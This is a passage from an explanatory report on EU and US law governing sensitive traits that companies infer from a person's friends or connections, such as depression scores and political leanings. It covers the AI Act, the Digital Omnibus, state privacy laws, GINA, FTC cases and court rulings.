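In the life insurer's case, the test does more than the current right of correction. The insurer would have to defend its use of friends' posts about depression, and showing that the 23% was calculated correctly would not be enough. It would also have to say how often the people it flags have had the illness. Nadia could point out that the program doesn't distinguish between patients and helpline volunteers. The first requirement is the weak point, because people disagree about which data are an acceptable basis, and the proposal leaves that question to regulators and courts. Without that requirement, the test would check only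 accuracy, which wouldn't protect Ruth because an accurate guess exposes her.

The opposite complaint is that the law already protects too much. If a partner's name reveals orientation, then a surname can reveal ethnic origin and an address can reveal religion. *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law*, a journal article on *Lindenapotheke*, asks whether the notion of sensitive data has any limits left. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that AI makes it "nearly impossible" to decide which data are sensitive. He adds that AI undermines consent, because people can't agree in advance to conclusions that nobody has foreseen. In his view, laws that ignore inferences let companies infer what they may not collect, while laws that include them make almost everything sensitive. His earlier *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) proposed regulating the use of data and the risk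 of harm instead of the type of data.

The objection is strongest against treating raw data as sensitive because of what somebody might deduce from it. It is much weaker against a company that has produced a depression score, because the score's purpose is clear. Applying Article 9 strictly to the inference and the GDPR's ordinary rules to the friend list would answer most of the objection, but this is difficult without new legislation because the CJEU has said that a company's aim is irrelevant.

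### Bans on particular uses

Some newer EU laws do regulate uses. They apply alongside the GDPR, and each covers only part of the problem.

| Law | What it bans | Where inference from friends stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, biometric categorisation | Using biometric data, such as face images, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Outside the ban, because a friend list is not biometric data |
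| AI Act, crime prediction | Predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Inside the ban only if the profile is the sole basis |
| Digital Services Act | Showing users of online platforms advertisements based on profiling with special category data | Inside the ban for advertisements, but not for other uses |
| Political advertising regulation | Targeting online political advertisements with special category data, or with data not collected from the person | Inside the ban |

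The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The ban on biometric categorisation would cover a program like Wang and Kosinski's, which guessed sexual orientation from photographs, if somebody used it on individuals. It would not cover a program that reached the same conclusion from friend lists, although the harm to the person would be the same. It also does not cover inferences about health. The ban on crime prediction has a similar gap, since the police could still use a score based on a person's associates if they combined it with other evidence. In June 2026 Parliament approved changes that simplify the act and, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), keep its main provisions.

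The Digital Services Act's ban on targeting advertisements using special category data applies even if the user has consented. Given the CJEU's reading of special category data, the ban should also cover advertisements based on an inferred trait. In 2024 civil society groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target members of particular groups, which might reveal their politics, religion or health. After the European Commission asked for information, LinkedIn removed the option in the EU. But the ban doesn't apply to small companies or stop a platform from inferring the trait for another purpose, such as ranking posts or suggesting friends. The rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, go further. They require the data to come from the person and the person to consent explicitly, so a campaign can't target a voter because of what the voter's friends have said.

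### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. A draft that leaked shortly before would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have undone much of *OT*. The Commission dropped this limit from the published proposal but kept a narrower definition of personal data. Under that definition, information would not count as personal for a company that couldn't itself identify the person, even if somebody else could. A company that stored coded phone numbers, as WhatsApp did, could have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to those numbers.

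The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They rejected the new definition after criticism from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They would instead add rules on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and numbers with codes. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

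The Council would also allow companies to use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. Rudl adds that companies could cite their legitimate interests as the basis for training on personal data, though people could object. This matters for inference from friends because, as Mühlhoff points out, data from people who disclose a trait can train a model that predicts it for everyone else. Permission to train would not by itself allow a company to apply the model to Ruth, since the GDPR requires a legal basis for each use. But objecting to the training would help her little, because the model could learn the pattern from other people's data.

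A coalition of civil society groups, trade unions and academics wrote to legislators in November 2026 that the package would considerably weaken data protection (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Parliament hasn't settled its position. noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the GDPR and related rules (*Ranking*, 2026). Rudl expected a position in February 2027, but in December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that talks had paused because of a split within the largest party group. Parliament and the Council can't start negotiating until Parliament agrees on a position, so the current definitions of personal and special category data, and the CJEU's broad reading of them, still apply.

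## Does United States law protect inferred traits?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and so no counterpart to the GDPR. Whether the law protects a person depends on where they live, which trait is inferred and what kind of company made the inference. Some federal laws cover particular sectors, such as the credit-reporting and fair-lending laws that apply to lenders. About twenty states have general privacy laws, and several now explicitly cover inferences.

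### A depression score in five states

Most of these state laws protect any resident acting in a private capacity, even one who is not a customer. Suppose a social network uses posts by Ruth's friends to give her a depression score, although she has no account. The table shows how five states' laws would apply to her if the score counts as information about her health.

| State | What the company needs first | Can Ruth see the score? | Can she have it deleted? |
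|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing, though Ruth can tell it to limit how it uses the score | Yes | Only if a data broker holds it |
| Washington | Her consent | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado | Her consent | Yes | Yes |
| Connecticut | Her consent | Probably | Probably |
| Maryland | A service she requested that strictly requires the score | Probably | Probably |

The California Consumer Privacy Act lists inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone. The California Attorney General, in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022), concluded that people have a right to see these inferences, including those the business generated itself. The act covers information collected "about" a person, so the underlying facts can come from that person, a public record or a broker. The opinion doesn't discuss friends' posts, but the same reading should cover a score based on them.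 Courts give the Attorney General's opinions weight but don't have to follow them. A business can't withhold an inference just by calling it a trade secret, though it can keep its algorithm secret.

The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information collected from the person, so the company could show Ruth her score and then keep it. She wouldn't need an account to ask, because the state's regulations let a company verify someone by matching about three details it already holds and obtaining a signed declaration. Ruth's name, mobile number and email address in Nadia's address book might be enough for the match.

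California has stricter rules for data brokers, which are businesses that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to act on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website, and they must delete inferences as well. This duty doesn't apply to a social network that uses its scores only internally.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most businesses in March 2024, comes closest to regulating inference. It counts inferring health data as collecting it, so a company needs Ruth's consent before it infers anything about her health, unless she has requested a service that requires it. If the company can't contact her to ask, the rule effectively bans it from scoring her. The act applies to companies of any size, and residents can sue. But it covers only health, and only information that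 "identifies" a person's health status, which a 23% chance of past depression may not do.

Colorado's wording fits weak guesses better. Its privacy rules define "sensitive data inferences" as those a company uses to indicate a person's health, sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity or citizenship. A company can use these inferences without consent only if, among other conditions, the purpose would be obvious to the person and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours. The purpose is unlikely to be obvious to someone who has never dealt with the company.

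Maryland's law has applied to companies' data processing since April 2026. Even with a person's consent, a company may process their sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a service that person requested. Luis's request for friend suggestions therefore can't justify a depression score for Ruth.

None of these five laws treats political views as sensitive, so a company could estimate which party Ruth supports without asking her first, as Austria's postal service did. In California, she could at least find out the company's estimate.

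*Privacy by Proxy*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), cautions that neither the GDPR nor American law clearly addresses people whom a company discovers through someone else's data. CJEU rulings have since made that too pessimistic for Europe, but it still fairly describes much American law. As in Europe, Ruth would also have to suspect that the score exists.

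### Changes in Connecticut

Connecticut amended its privacy law in 2025 and 2026. Since 1 July 2026, the law has covered any business that processes sensitive data, apart from listed exemptions, and has given people access to inferences about them. WilmerHale's *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections* (2026) quotes the new right as covering inferences "derived from such personal data", meaning the person's own data. A company could argue that a score based on Ruth's friends' posts falls outside this right. Ruth could reply that her ties to those friends are also her data, and that the company needed them to calculate the score.

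Connecticut's 2025 amendments also let people question an automated decision that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. Kim's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)* points out that these rights apply only "if feasible", and that people can correct the data and have the decision reconsidered only if it concerned housing. Minnesota also requires companies to tell people what they could have done to get a different result, which for a score based on friends might be having different friends.

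The amendments exempt insurers altogether, according to Kim. Connecticut's privacy law would not help Ruth if a life insurer raised her premium because of her friends' posts.

Since October 2026, people in Connecticut have also been able to delete profiles that companies compile from public information and offer online or for sale, along with inferences drawn from that information. Data brokers must register by January 2027, and by July 2028 the state must let people send a single deletion request to all of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time’s the Charm* describes Connecticut as the second state to combine registration with a shared deletion system.

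### A federal bill that would override the states

Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026) counted 49 federal privacy bills by September. One of them, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act, would require consent for sensitive data but protect inferred traits less than several states do. Its definition of sensitive data includes data that "discloses" a health diagnosis or sexual orientation, among other traits, but doesn't mention inferences or political views. A depression score based on friends' posts is not a diagnosis, so the definition might not cover it.

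The bill would let people opt out of profiling that leads a company to deny them health care, rented housing or a job, but not profiling that leads it to deny them insurance or a loan. It also excludes some information that other people have made public. If Ruth told a friend about her depression without restricting who could know, and the friend then posted about it, the bill might not cover the post.

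The bill would also block any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which would probably displace most of the protections in the table. California's privacy agency opposes it for that reason, saying more than 100 million Americans would lose protections, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). Passage looks unlikely for now. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action since the bill was introduced and sent to committee on 21 April 2026. ITIF, a think tank that views the bill favourably, expects any federal privacy bill to face an "uphill battle" (*Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills*, 2026).

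### A statute written for relatives

Congress has directly addressed information about one person that comes from another, but only for families. Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA), a person's genetic information includes their own genetic tests, their relatives' tests and any disease that has appeared in those relatives. If a woman's father has Huntington's disease, his diagnosis is legally part of her genetic information, even if she has never taken a test.

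Health insurers may not use this information to refuse coverage or set premiums. Employers with at least 15 workers may not use it to hire or fire, and generally may not ask for it. The retailer Dollar General paid $1 million in 2023 to settle a federal lawsuit that accused it of requiring job applicants to disclose the medical histories of relatives, including grandparents.

The act avoids the question that remains open in Connecticut because it treats a relative's illness as the person's own information from the start. It can do this because a family tree provides a definite list of relatives whose illnesses count. The list extends to the fourth degree, which includes first cousins and their children but not the third cousins who help police identify suspects.

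GINA doesn't mention friends, and it may not protect an employee who is fired because of a spouse's illness. In 2012 a federal court in Virginia dismissed a claim by a man who said he had lost his job because his wife had multiple sclerosis. The court found that no genetic information was involved because her illness did not predict whether he would develop it. Regulations under the act also excuse a supervisor who comes across an employee's family medical history on a social media profile that the employee has let them see. GINA doesn't apply to lenders, landlords, or life, disability or long-term care insurers.

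### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices throughout most of the economy, even without a specific privacy statute. In its largest privacy case, which concerned data sharing rather than inferred traits, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion after the FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had let apps collect data about their users' friends despite the friends' privacy settings.

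In a 2023 case, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had given Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy so that Facebook could find similar people and show them advertisements. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds to its customers, but the people whom Facebook judged similar to them received nothing. The case is evidence that companies use one group's sensitive data to pick out other people, though it doesn't show whether Facebook used friendships to match them.

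In December 2024 the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling inferences about people's health decisions, political activities and religious views, which the company had drawn from their phones' movements. In a parallel case, the FTC objected to another broker, Mobilewalla, sorting people by sensitive traits. Both companies settled, and the FTC finalised the orders in January 2025.

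Such orders normally last 20 years, but they bind only the companies that accepted them, and no court tested the theory in either case. Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the agency's chair that same January, agreed that selling precise location data without consent was unlawful. But he dissented from the charges about inferences, arguing that the FTC Act doesn't restrict what a company may conclude from data it obtained lawfully. On that view, the FTC would have little basis to act against a company that scored Ruth using lawfully obtained posts, unless the company had deceived someone.

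### Membership lists

The Constitution offers some protection for political ties, though only against the government. In 1956 Alabama sued the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, and demanded the names and addresses of its members in the state. The association refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It held that forced disclosure would deter people from joining, since members whose names had become known had lost jobs and received threats.

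The ruling's reasoning applies well to inference from connections, since group memberships can reveal much more than friendships do, as Zheleva and Getoor found on Flickr. But the Constitution doesn't stop a company from compiling a list of a group's members, guessing their politics or selling the result. Courts haven't settled how far the ruling limits a government that buys such a list instead of demanding it.

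### Consent, sensitive data and the alternatives

Most of the state laws rely on consent and on a list of sensitive traits, and Solove argues that inference undermines both. One of his examples is the retailer Target, which reportedly identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins. The customers knew that Target recorded their purchases but not that the record revealed a pregnancy, so Solove considers any consent they gave meaningless. Ruth's case is harder still, because nobody gave her a notice.

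Solove overstates how accurate the guesses are. He writes that researchers correctly inferred political party from Facebook Likes 85% of the time and race 95% of the time, but those figures are AUCs, not percentages of correct guesses. His argument doesn't depend on them, because a company can act on a poor guess as easily as on a good one.

Washington's law partly addresses the objection about consent. It treats the inference as a separate act, so a shop would need permission for the pregnancy score as well as for the shopping record. The state's attorney general uses nearly the same example in guidance on the law. Customers may still click "agree" without reading, but the shop would have to name the inference in its request.

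A more thorough reply is to regulate what companies do with data and the harm that results, as Solove himself has proposed. GINA already does this for family history. Health insurers may not charge a person more because of a parent's illness, even though it can accurately predict that person's risk. A looser Colorado law, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside data, including people's social media habits, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sexual orientation, disability and certain other characteristics. Unlike Connecticut's privacy law, it covers Ruth's life insurer, but the insurer could defend a score that accurately predicted claims.

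Regulating harmful uses requires deciding which uses are harmful. Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, notes that it is difficult to prevent harmful inferences while allowing scientific ones. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm From Inference* proposes also regulating a model's capacity to make sensitive inferences, partly through mandatory impact assessments. That might catch a dangerous system before anyone used it. But a neighbour vote takes only a few lines of code, so the capacity to infer a trait from friends is hard to restrict without also restricting access to friend lists.

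Harm can also be difficult to prove in court. The credit bureau TransUnion flagged thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers because their names resembled names on the list. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue for damages over the false label, but the other 6,332 could not because the label had stayed in TransUnion's files. By the same reasoning, Nadia probably couldn't sue in federal court over a false depression score that a company stored but never shared. A state regulator wouldn't have to show that the score had injured her.
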